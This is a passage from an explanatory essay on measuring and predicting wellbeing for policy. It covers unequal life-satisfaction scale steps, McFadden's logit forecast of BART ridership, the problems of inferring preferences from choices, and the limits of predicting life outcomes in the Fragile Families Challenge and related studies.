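B wins when the two gaps are equal and loses when the lower gap is more than one and a half times the upper one. If the same group had been ahead at both points, no choice of scores could have reversed the result. Bond and Lang also pointed out that people who give the same answer may differ in how satisfied they are, which can mislead a researcher even if the steps are equal. But when researchers measured life satisfaction on both a coarse scale and a continuous one, the results were nearly identical.

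That comparison comes from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026), which also examines how unequal the steps are. Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States. After answering the life satisfaction question, each person saw a line with a movable marker for each answer between 0 and 10, and spaced the markers to show how they had understood the scale. The markers started in random places so that they wouldn't suggest equal gaps.

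Kaiser and Lepinteur scored how unevenly each person spaced the points on the scale, from 0 (all the gaps are equal) to 1 (a single gap takes up the whole scale). The average was 0.17 in their preferred calculation, and between 0.15 and 0.20 in the others. About 36% of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Roughly another third scored below 0.2, and very few scored above 0.5.

How people arrange the markers shows how they think about the numbers, which may differ from how they use the numbers to report their satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore tried other methods. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which showed how much height each step covered. The score was about 0.14. For weight it was 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. Rating height is very different from rating satisfaction, but the agreement between the methods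 makes it unlikely that most people use extremely uneven scales.

The ranking of groups A and B reverses once the middle answer is worth more than 1.2. A value of 1.2 gives a score of exactly 0.2, which is at the edge of what Kaiser and Lepinteur treat as plausible, and a value of 1.5 gives a score of 0.5. The comparison is only rough, because they studied a scale with eleven answers and this scale has three.

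They then applied the same test to 28,522 estimates from 73 papers published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. For each estimate, they looked for the least uneven spacing that would reverse its sign, so that something associated with higher satisfaction would become associated with lower satisfaction. They could reverse about 60% of the signs if they allowed any spacing that kept the answers in order, and about 25% if they allowed only plausible spacing.

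The 25% is a worst case, because it assumes the uneven gaps fall wherever they would distort each estimate most. Many of the estimates were also for background factors that the original researchers weren't studying. Plausible spacing reversed almost none of the results that the papers' conclusions depended on and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Someone who wants to know whether unemployment makes people less satisfied can probably trust the surveys.

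### Why a price needs more than the right sign

The Treasury also needs to know how large an effect is compared with the effect of money, which is much harder to establish. Nine of the studies that Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed had estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. Dividing the effect of unemployment by the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income gives the rate at which income makes up for unemployment. The average ratio across the studies ranged from −1 to −10 depending on the spacing of the scale, and from −2 to −5 even with plausible spacing.

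The formula behind the Treasury's high value multiplies this ratio by income to get the money equivalent of an effect. For someone earning £30,673, a year of unemployment would therefore cost the equivalent of about £61,000 at one end of the plausible range and £153,000 at the other. This is on top of lost wages, since the studies hold income constant. A job scheme could easily pass a cost-benefit test at the higher figure and fail at the lower, even though there is wide agreement that unemployment is bad for people.

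More data wouldn't fix this. Kaiser and Lepinteur also analysed 1.2 million American survey responses, where the ratio was −1.647 with equal steps. They calculated how much a person's income would have to rise to make up fully for being unemployed, rather than multiplying the ratio by income. The required rise was e^1.647 − 1, or about 4.2 times existing income, which is $226,000 a year for someone on the median income of $54,000. Plausible changes in the spacing of the steps gave figures from $186,000 to $312,000.

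A single official price at least prevents each department from choosing whichever income effect suits its own project. But the price also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The low value divides the worth of a healthy year evenly among the seven steps from 1 to 8. If the steps near the bottom are larger than those near the top, £10,023 is right only as an average, and the Treasury would undervalue moving someone from 2 to 3 and overvalue moving someone from 7 to 8.

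### Whether people use the scale alike

Two people could both use equal steps and still mean different things by a 7. This is Robbins's objection to comparing people's satisfactions, applied to surveys. As in the earlier example of Ann and Bob, bunched answers distort a total of gains, although scores that are all too low by the same amount don't. If everyone in the befriending trial bunched their answers as Ann did, the true gain would be 0.6 points instead of the measured 0.3, and the scheme would be worth twice as much.

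These differences distort comparisons between large groups less if they are unrelated to who is in each group. Kaiser and Lepinteur found some evidence that they are largely unrelated. More educated people and white people spaced their answers slightly more evenly than others, but age, income and the other characteristics they recorded made little difference. Together, these characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation in spacing.

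However, this finding concerns how evenly people space their answers. It doesn't show that they attach the same level of satisfaction to each end of the scale. The labels help, since everyone sees that 10 means "completely" satisfied, but someone who can imagine a much better life may need more to answer 10 than someone who can't. The same person's standard can also change. A man who rates his life 7 before an accident and 7 a year afterwards may have recovered, or he may have lowered his standard for a 7.

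The economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues have studied how people differ in stretching or compressing a rating scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite this work as evidence that a person's way of using scales is a stable trait that carries over from one subject to another. If so, researchers could ask people to rate things with known answers, such as height, work out how each person uses the scale, and correct their satisfaction scores. The correction would still assume that someone who bunches their ratings of height bunches their ratings of life by the same amount. Researchers can't check this directly because they have no independent measure of satisfaction.

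### Whether satisfaction is what people want

People's answers seem to reflect something that matters to them. In research that Kaiser and Lepinteur describe, people who reported less satisfaction with their jobs or homes were more likely to leave them later, and the likelihood fell fairly steadily as reported satisfaction rose. This makes the answers hard to dismiss as noise, though it doesn't show that satisfaction is the only thing people care about.

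Britain's statisticians also ask people whether they feel that the things they do are worthwhile, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt. The answers can conflict. HM Treasury notes that a more demanding job can cause more stress and also give people a greater sense of purpose. A hedonist would look mainly at how people felt, and might well judge such a job differently from someone who asked how satisfied they were with life as a whole. The Treasury bases its price on the life satisfaction question alone, which lets each person decide how much purpose, happiness and anxiety count. This is attractive if people are good judges of their own lives.

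People's judgements of their lives also depend on what they expect. MacLennan and Stead accept that age and circumstances probably affect people's answers. Someone who has never had much may answer 8 in conditions that would lead someone else to answer 5. Improving those conditions might then produce few WELLBYs, even if an objective list theorist would say that the person's life had become much better. People also sometimes knowingly choose something that will leave them less satisfied. A daughter might give up a job she loves to look after her father, and a policy that made this easier could lower her survey answer even though she had got what she wanted.

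According to Bahl, the life satisfaction question isn't suitable for children under 10, who make up about 11% of the British population. Isaac Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, proposes estimating young children's satisfaction from other measures, such as their happiness or behaviour, and giving each point the same price as an adult's. For babies and pre-school children, Bahl thinks health may be the only part of wellbeing that officials can value directly.

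## Forecasting commuters' choices in San Francisco, and whether choices are random

A planner who knows what each outcome is worth to people still has to predict what they will do. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden tested a new method of prediction on Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART, an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. Before it opened, he wanted to forecast how many commuters would use it.

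Transport planners at the time relied on gravity models. These divide a region into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with the number of people or jobs in each and falls with journey time. As McFadden explained in Access Magazine, gravity models leave out details such as whether someone has a car available, and they are poor at predicting the use of a kind of transport that doesn't exist yet. He modelled the choices of individual travellers instead. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

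The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. He later wrote that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport, which would have made their BART forecast too high. They had also overestimated how many people would take the bus once BART was open, which would have made it too low. These errors probably offset each other, so the close match was partly luck. The official forecast was also easy to beat because, by McFadden's account, it was based very loosely on a gravity model, with some boosterism added.

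### The logit formula

McFadden's method uses a random utility model. The utility of each option to a commuter is V + ε, where V depends on things the researcher can measure, such as time and cost, and ε covers everything else, such as a dislike of driving in the rain or the need to collect a child on the way home. The commuter chooses the option with the highest utility, but the researcher doesn't know ε and so can predict only the probability of each choice.

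To calculate the probabilities, the researcher has to assume how ε varies. The usual assumption is that each option's ε is independent of the others and has a chance of exp(−e^(−x)) of being no higher than x. Suppose the ε for option i equals x. Option i then beats option j if the ε for j is below Vᵢ − Vⱼ + x. Multiplying the chances of beating every rival, and averaging over all possible values of x, gives

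P(i) = ∫ exp(−S e^(−x)) e^(−x) dx, where S is the sum of exp(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) over all options, including i itself.

Writing t for e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Therefore

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(Vⱼ) over all options.

This is the logit formula. For example, with invented numbers, a commuter might have V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.5 × dollars.

| | Minutes | Cost | V | exp(V) | Chance before the train | Chance after |
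|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | $2.00 | −2.5 | 0.082 | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| Bus | 60 | $1.00 | −3.5 | 0.030 | 26.9% | 18.6% |
| Train | 45 | $1.50 | −3.0 | 0.050 | | 30.7% |

The researcher can make this forecast before anyone has ridden the train. She uses the trips people already make by car and bus to estimate the weights they put on minutes and dollars, then applies those weights to the train's timetable and fare. To predict the train's share of trips, she averages the chance of taking it over a representative sample of commuters.

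### Red buses and blue buses

In this example the commuter is 2.7 times as likely to drive as to take the bus, both before and after the train opens. The logit formula always keeps this ratio fixed when an option is added, because the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on those two. This can lead to absurd predictions. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The formula now gives each of the three options a chance of one third, so her predicted chance of driving falls from a half to a third. A real commuter would still drive half the time and split her bus trips between the two colours.

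The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the random terms are independent. If a commuter dislikes the red bus for reasons the researcher can't see, she will dislike the blue one for the same reasons. Trains and buses have less in common than two buses, but both involve timetables and sitting with strangers. A new railway will therefore tend to take more passengers from buses, and fewer from cars, than the formula predicts. McFadden's team overestimated bus use, which is an error in this direction, although he doesn't say that the formula caused it. Economists have since developed versions of the formula that group similar options, so that a commuter in effect chooses between driving and public transport before she chooses a particular bus or train.

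### What "random" means

The random term can stand for the researcher's ignorance. McFadden started from the fact that people have different tastes, so given the same fares and journey times, some drive and others take the train. Each person may be certain what they want. But the term can also describe one person whose tastes change from day to day, or one with steady tastes who sometimes fails to pick what she likes best. All three can produce the same percentages, so someone who only wants to forecast ridership can often ignore the difference.

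A planner who wants to know whether the railway is good for people can't ignore the question of what the random term represents. Suppose first that it represents real reasons that the researcher can't see. When the commuter in the example takes the train, it is then her best option that day, so opening the railway can only help her. Apart from a constant, the average utility of her best option is the logarithm of the sum of the exp(V) figures. This logarithm rises from −2.19 to −1.82 when the train opens. Since a dollar is worth 0.5 units of utility to her, the gain is about 73 cents a trip.

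Now suppose that the random term consists entirely of mistakes. Only V matters to her wellbeing, and the car always has the highest V, so every trip by bus or train is a mistake. The railway adds another option that she can choose by mistake, so her average V falls from −2.77 to −2.84, a loss of about 14 cents a trip. The planner has the same data and the same forecast in both cases, but the railway makes the commuter better off in the first case and worse off in the second.

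If the commuter's tastes change from day to day, the planner has to decide which tastes count. If the planner judges each trip by that morning's tastes, the gain is again 73 cents. Using more settled tastes would give a smaller gain or a loss. Real commuters' choices probably vary for all of these reasons, and the logit formula doesn't show how much each one contributes.

The formula also measures V only relative to the size of the random term. Suppose the car is better than the bus by one unit for both Ann and Bob, but Bob's random term is ten times as large as Ann's. Ann will drive on 73% of days and Bob on 52%. An economist who assumes that their random terms are the same size will conclude that Bob is almost indifferent, when he may care as much as Ann but be less attentive. If a planner then adds up these estimated utilities, Bob's gain from having a car counts for a tenth of Ann's.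 Argenziano and Gilboa's method of counting noticeable differences has the same problem.

Comparisons within one person's choices are safer. In the example, a minute matters a tenth as much as a dollar, so the commuter would pay 10 cents to save a minute. Changing the size of the random term multiplies both weights by the same number, so this price stays the same. Transport officials can therefore estimate what people would pay for a faster journey, even if they can't tell how much people care about the journey overall.

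### Asking the same question again

Researchers can separate some of these meanings by asking one person the same question several times. If she changes her answer when nothing relevant has changed, differences between people can't explain it. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people ten pairs of gambles, 20 times each, and many answered inconsistently. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 100 questions of this kind on two occasions. They were testing whether newer theories described people's choices better than expected utility theory, in which a person weights the utility of each possible result by its probability. For many participants, they couldn't establish that several of the newer theories were better.

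Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested why people change their answers to the same question. Participants chose between lotteries, and one randomly selected choice determined what they were paid. In one part of the experiment, some questions came up three times with other questions in between, and 90% of participants gave different answers to at least one of them. Mistakes or changing moods could explain this.

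In another part, the experimenters told participants in advance that they would answer each question three times in a row. Tastes shouldn't change much within a few seconds, and someone who has just thought about a question has little reason to start again. Yet 71% gave different answers to the same question, and most of them said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge their bets. In addition, 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide.

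This adds another possible meaning of "random", in which people prefer a mixture to either option alone. The experiment encouraged this because participants were paid for only one choice and could spread their risk by varying their answers, whereas a commuter has to make every trip she chooses. But in a smaller experiment that used one of the questions with stakes ten times higher, half of the participants still switched. In other small experiments, 34% switched when choosing between amounts of money at different times, and 42% when dividing money between people.

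Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their results depend on assuming that tastes stay fixed between consecutive questions. If tastes can jump from one moment to the next, a random utility model could explain the results too. Economists still disagree about how often people randomise deliberately, but the evidence is clearer about when they switch. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that essentially nobody switched when one option was clearly better.

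Moral judgements show a similar pattern. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In their larger study, 82 participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

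Three of the six repeated cases were easy, and almost everyone agreed on the answer. In the hardest of the six, one patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant, while the other would gain 20 years, had no dependants and could work longer hours. The patients also differed in weight and in time on the waiting list. The answers split 53% to 47%. Boerstler and colleagues found that, on average, each person gave their own more common answer about 99% of the time in each easy case and 86% of the time in this hard one.

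Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 presentations would score about 59% on this measure. Most of the disagreement about the hard case was therefore between people with fairly steady views, as in McFadden's original interpretation of the random term. Misclicks weren't the main cause of the remaining inconsistency, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. People were less consistent on the cases they found difficult.

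This matters to anyone who surveys people once and treats their answers as their values. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) points out that proposals to base kidney allocation on such surveys assume people have stable and well-defined moral preferences. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models' choices with people's, describes disagreement and hesitation as pervasive in human judgements of this kind. A survey of many people might still give a stable total if their changes of answer cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues measured only individuals' consistency, so their results don't show whether this happens.

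### Orderly demand from random households

Even if a total is stable and responds sensibly to prices, it may not reflect anyone's preferences. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that market demand can fall as prices rise even if no household chooses rationally. Peck (2004) describes the two kinds of irrational household Becker considered. Some try to keep buying what they bought before, and others choose at random from what they can afford.

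If a large number of households each divide £100 at random between wine and other things, with every division equally likely, they spend an average of £50 on wine. At £5 a bottle they buy an average of 10 bottles, and at £10 a bottle they buy 5. They would still buy less wine than before if they were compensated for the higher price. If the planner gives each household another £50, it can afford the old average of 10 bottles and £50 of other things, but households now spend an average of £75 on wine, which buys 7.5 bottles.

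An economist who saw only the averages could explain them perfectly by imagining one household that likes wine and other things equally and always spends half its money on each. She could then calculate how much a tax on wine would harm this household, though no real household has these preferences. The same problem arises when economists treat a whole economy as one person.

Becker's argument has limits. The economist Israel Kirzner replied in 1962 that somebody in a market has to act purposefully to change prices, as Econlib recounts. Random choice also produces only a general tendency to buy less at higher prices, and economists can often check much more than that. For example, they can observe one household repeatedly and see whether its choices are consistent with each other. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* reviews six experiments that use Becker's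 random consumers as a rival explanation of what individuals choose. McFadden's surveys recorded individual trips, which makes them better evidence of preferences than a total would be. The accuracy of his 6.3% forecast is weaker evidence, because a total can be right for many reasons.

### What someone wants and how they err

Even perfect information about what a person would do isn't enough to work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how machines could learn people's goals by watching them. The paper splits behaviour into a goal, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a decision procedure, which turns the goal into actions. The decision procedure includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce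 together.

Suppose a woman always takes the fastest route to work. She may want to arrive early and always choose the best route for doing so. But she would behave the same way if she wanted to arrive late and always chose the worst route for doing so. More generally, any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some decision procedure that would lead from one to the other. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the proof of this already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

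The logit formula allows the same reversal. If we replace V with −V and change the formula so that people are more likely to choose options with lower values, every percentage stays the same. Economists rule this out by assuming that people usually choose what is better for them. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the percentages.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe a goal and a decision procedure together. Reversing both adds almost nothing to its length. The observer also learns nothing from some very short descriptions, such as one in which the woman has no goals and simply acts as she does.

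A realistic description is probably much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A full account of what those people wanted would have to specify how strong this effect was for each person and each product, and why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this part of their case but don't prove it, since nobody has precisely defined a realistic description.

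Some explanations of commuters' choices are implausible, such as that they want to be late and are very bad at it. It is harder to choose between two explanations when both are plausible. McFadden notes that drivers respond more to costs they pay on the spot, such as parking, than to the wear on their cars. Suppose driving costs the commuter in the earlier example an extra $1 a trip in wear, which has no effect on her choices. If she knows about this cost and doesn't mind it, the car is still better for her than the train. If she overlooks it, the true V for the car is −3.0, the same as for the train. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the planner has to judge whether she is making a mistake.

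### Adding assumptions or other evidence

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and how people tend to go wrong. They suggest that a machine would need some of these assumptions to infer preferences, not that preferences are unknowable. Hausman's truisms about wellbeing could serve the same purpose for a planner.

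The simplest added assumption is that people choose better options more often and make random mistakes, as in the logit formula. This fails when mistakes are systematic. For example, someone who puts off saving for retirement every month will look like someone who doesn't want a pension. Other researchers have therefore included specific biases in their models, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated them together with people's goals. This method is only as good as the researchers' list of biases, and people don't always agree on what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

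McFadden gives a reason to think that ordinary choices are fairly close to people's interests. People learn to distrust their own perceptions, so they add up the distances on a map, for instance, instead of judging by eye. This stops their choices from straying too far from their interests. The argument is convincing for a journey people make every morning, because they soon find out if they chose badly, but less so for choosing a pension, where they may not find out for 30 years.

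A planner can also ask people what they want. McFadden writes that transport researchers now get better forecasts by questioning people in detail about hypothetical choices. The cold-water research also suggested that people choose better when they compare descriptions side by side. But answering a question is also a kind of behaviour, and to use the answer as evidence, the planner has to assume that people know what they want and report it honestly. This assumption is usually more plausible than assuming they never make mistakes.

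### Judging welfare from inconsistent choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid these assumptions by working with choices alone. Their rule in *Beyond revealed preference* is roughly that x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the planner doesn't rank them. For example, if a commuter never takes the bus when the train is available, the planner can say that the train is better for her than the bus. But if she takes the train on some days and the car on others when both are available, the planner can't say which of those two is better for her.

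Under weak assumptions, the rule never produces cycles in which x is better than y, y better than z and z better than x. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choice. For someone whose choices are fully consistent, their rule gives the same answers as standard welfare economics. Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that defining welfare by choice avoids assumptions about people's underlying aims that may be impossible to verify.

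The drawback is that the rule often can't rank the options. In the logit model every option has some chance of being chosen, so over enough mornings the commuter will choose each of them and the planner can't rank any. Even in the easy kidney cases, where people were about 99% consistent, one slip removes a ranking that nobody doubts. The planner could ignore rare choices as slips, or ignore choices that people made while misinformed. But she would then be deciding which choices are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that she can't infer this from behaviour alone.

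Under the rule, an option also counts as better for a person if she chooses it by mistake every time. If a driver always overlooks the wear on her car and so never takes the train, the planner has to conclude that driving is better for her. The man with amnesia uses both of his toasters because he forgets that one gives him electric shocks, so the planner can't say that the working toaster is better for him.

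## The Fragile Families Challenge and the prediction of individual lives

McFadden could ask commuters about their choice and then observe it. To value a school reform or a housing subsidy, a planner has to predict how people's lives will go over many years, which also depends on illness, luck and other people's decisions. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to see how well anyone could make such predictions.

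The Fragile Families Challenge used a study that has followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers collected information from parents, teachers and eventually the children themselves, at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. By 2017 they also had data for age 15 but hadn't released it, so the organisers could ask outsiders to predict it and then check the predictions.

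Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report that 160 teams submitted valid predictions of six outcomes at age 15. The teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, along with the outcomes for half of them, and had to predict the outcomes for the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), whether the family had been short of basics such as food and rent, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training.

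The organisers scored each set of predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark model did only slightly worse and beat many teams. Its four variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9.

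Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The best teams therefore probably did not lose much accuracy by choosing the wrong method from those available in 2017.

### What explaining 20% of the variance means

An R² of 0.2 means that the squared error is 20% lower than it would be from guessing the average. The typical error is therefore √(1 − 0.2) = 0.894 times as large, a reduction of about 11%. If guessing the average typically missed a child's grades by 0.70 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, the best model would miss by about 0.63. An R² of 0.05 reduces the typical error by only 2.5%. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2019) describes its own winning predictions as at most 20% better than guessing the average.

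The yes-or-no outcomes are harder to interpret. About 6% of families in the training data had faced eviction, compared with 21% for layoffs and 23% for job training. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, differences this large make it hard to compare R² between outcomes.

A prediction can also be useful when its R² is low. Suppose 60 out of 1,000 families will lose their homes. A model picks out 100 families, 22 of whom lose their homes, compared with 38 of the other 900. If the model predicts each group's actual rate, its R² is only 0.05, yet the families it picked are about five times as likely as the others to lose their homes. However, 78 of those 100 families keep their homes, and the model misses most of the families who lose theirs.

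### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* to find out why the predictions of grades were wrong. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The lead interviewer didn't know which children these were.

They divide the error into two parts. Imagine a group of children whose recorded answers are all identical. A model has to give them all the same prediction, and the best one is the group's average grade. Even that will be wrong for most of them, because their grades differ. In practice the model also has to estimate the average, and it may get it wrong. If X is a child's record, Y is the child's grade and f(X) is the model's prediction, then

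average of (Y − f(X))² = average variance of Y among children with the same X + average of (f(X) − true average of Y for that X)².

Lundberg and colleagues call the first part irreducible error and the second part learning error. The first is irreducible only for a given set of questions, since asking better ones could reduce it.

The interviews gave examples of irreducible error caused by events that no question at age 9 could have recorded. A girl referred to as Bella had a happy early childhood, but after the age-9 survey her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, who reported 1.75. He was attending an online school from the basement that term and often played video games there. His mother later stopped this, and his grades recovered.

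Better survey questions might have improved the predictions for two other children. Lola did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents provided an address near a better school. The survey hadn't recorded this help. Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

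Adding more families to the study would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Adding more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of children. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. An expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and consider only their separate and pairwise effects, but that would still leave 500,500 numbers to estimate from the 2,121 children in the training data.

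The interviews don't show how much of the error came from each source. It is easy to explain a child's grades after learning about her life, but another child might lose her father and keep doing well at school. Sara McLanahan, one of the contest's organisers, said in a research brief from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists are missing important variables. The interviews suggest both are true.

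### Hundreds of outcomes and one large register

Poor prediction extended beyond the Challenge's six outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain in R² over a model that used just one variable was 0.01. These results use half the families, because Cantrell and colleagues are keeping the rest for a final check.

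Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.53 for household income, 0.62 for the child's height, and 0.63 for whether the carer was married to the child's other parent. These outcomes tend to change slowly or follow a regular course. The child's sex and relative height at age 9 alone predicted height nearly as well as the full procedure. The income result is helpful to economists who describe people mainly by their income, but an R² of 0.53 still reduces the typical error by only 31%.

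Government registers cover far more people than a survey can. Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec in 2024. It uses Danish registers and treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. A Dutch contest called PreFer then tested a version of it against other methods. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

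The contest used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of actual births that a model predicts and the share of its predicted births that happen. A model therefore can't get a high score by predicting that everyone will have a child.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes used for training | 987 | about 4 million |
| Births found by the best model | 66% | 64% |
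| Predicted births that happened | 91% | 55% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 from a few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 from asking about plans for children | 0.64 | not available |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The survey has an advantage partly because more of the people in it had children, which makes a high F1 easier to get. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model's errors were still smaller. Its main advantage was that the survey asked people whether they planned to have children. Only 38% of the survey models beat a simple model based on that question alone. The life2vec model and a language model trained on written versions of people's records both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method's 0.59. Adding register data beyond about 100,000 people hardly helped.

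Sivak and colleagues estimated the highest possible scores by simulating people whose age, partnership and intentions were all known. The simulation randomly determined when they conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed, so even a perfect model of these people would make mistakes. The real limit may be lower, because chance also affects whom people meet and whether they keep their jobs. It could also be higher if biologists one day learn to predict some of what the simulation treats as chance.

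Life satisfaction would be the most useful outcome to predict for a planner who counts WELLBYs. Ekaterina Oparina and colleagues studied it using surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Machine learning predicted people's answers better than ordinary regression, but the absolute improvement was small. Using many more variables helped more, roughly doubling the predictive power of both methods.

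New kinds of information can sometimes improve predictions too. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports successful predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Cognition and education may be easier to predict than eviction or job loss, because an essay directly shows some of the abilities involved.

### Simulating people with language models

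Another approach is to give a language model information about a real person and ask it to answer questions as that person would. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the simulations reproduced people's answers to a large American social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

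The 85% score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation with this score matches 68% of them. This comparison is fair, since no simulation should have to predict a careless answer. But if 60% of people give the most common answer to each question, someone who always guesses that answer scores 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, without knowing anything about the individuals.

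Results on new questions have been weaker. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues compared people's answers with those of their "digital twins", language models given each person's detailed earlier answers. Across 19 studies, the average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2, equivalent to explaining roughly 4% of the variance. The detailed information helped the twins capture differences between people, but it didn't substantially improve predictions of the average answer.

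Other researchers train language models on people's behaviour instead of relying on instructions alone. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned from people's individual choices in psychology experiments. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) criticise such models for predicting behaviour without connecting it to anything interpretable, such as a person's values or personality. Their own model, Chiron, jointly estimates such traits and predicts behaviour. Its average accuracy in predicting individuals was 0.504 across 29 areas of behaviour, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose language models. This is a clear improvement, but the comparison is with other language models rather than with the simple statistical models that did so well in the Challenge.

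### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A planner may be able to predict a total accurately even when most of her individual predictions are poor. Suppose she predicts the life satisfaction of 10,000 people and is typically wrong by 2 points for each person. If the errors are independent and not biased in either direction, they mostly cancel. The typical error in the total is then 2 × √10,000 = 200 points, or 0.02 points per person.

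Now suppose she also failed to foresee a recession that lowers everyone's satisfaction by 0.1 points. This error is tiny beside the 2-point error for each individual, but it doesn't cancel. It adds 1,000 points to the error in the total. At the British Treasury's £13,000 a point, the shared error is worth £13 million and the independent errors typically only £2.6 million. Predicting more people makes the difference larger:

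| Error in the average | 10,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| From independent errors of 2 points | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| From a shared error of 0.1 points | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Cantrell and colleagues found signs that the quirks of a person's separate answers partly cancel when the answers are combined. As they had expected, the median R² was higher for measures that combined several questions (0.06) than for other outcomes (0.02).

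We can learn little about shared errors from the Challenge, because the teams had the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and the other half came from the same cohort. If a recession had made everyone poorer, the teams would have seen the effect in the data they already had. A real planner has to forecast before anyone reaches 15, which Salganik and colleagues acknowledge is harder. The planner also can't count on shared errors offsetting each other, as they probably did in McFadden's BART forecast.

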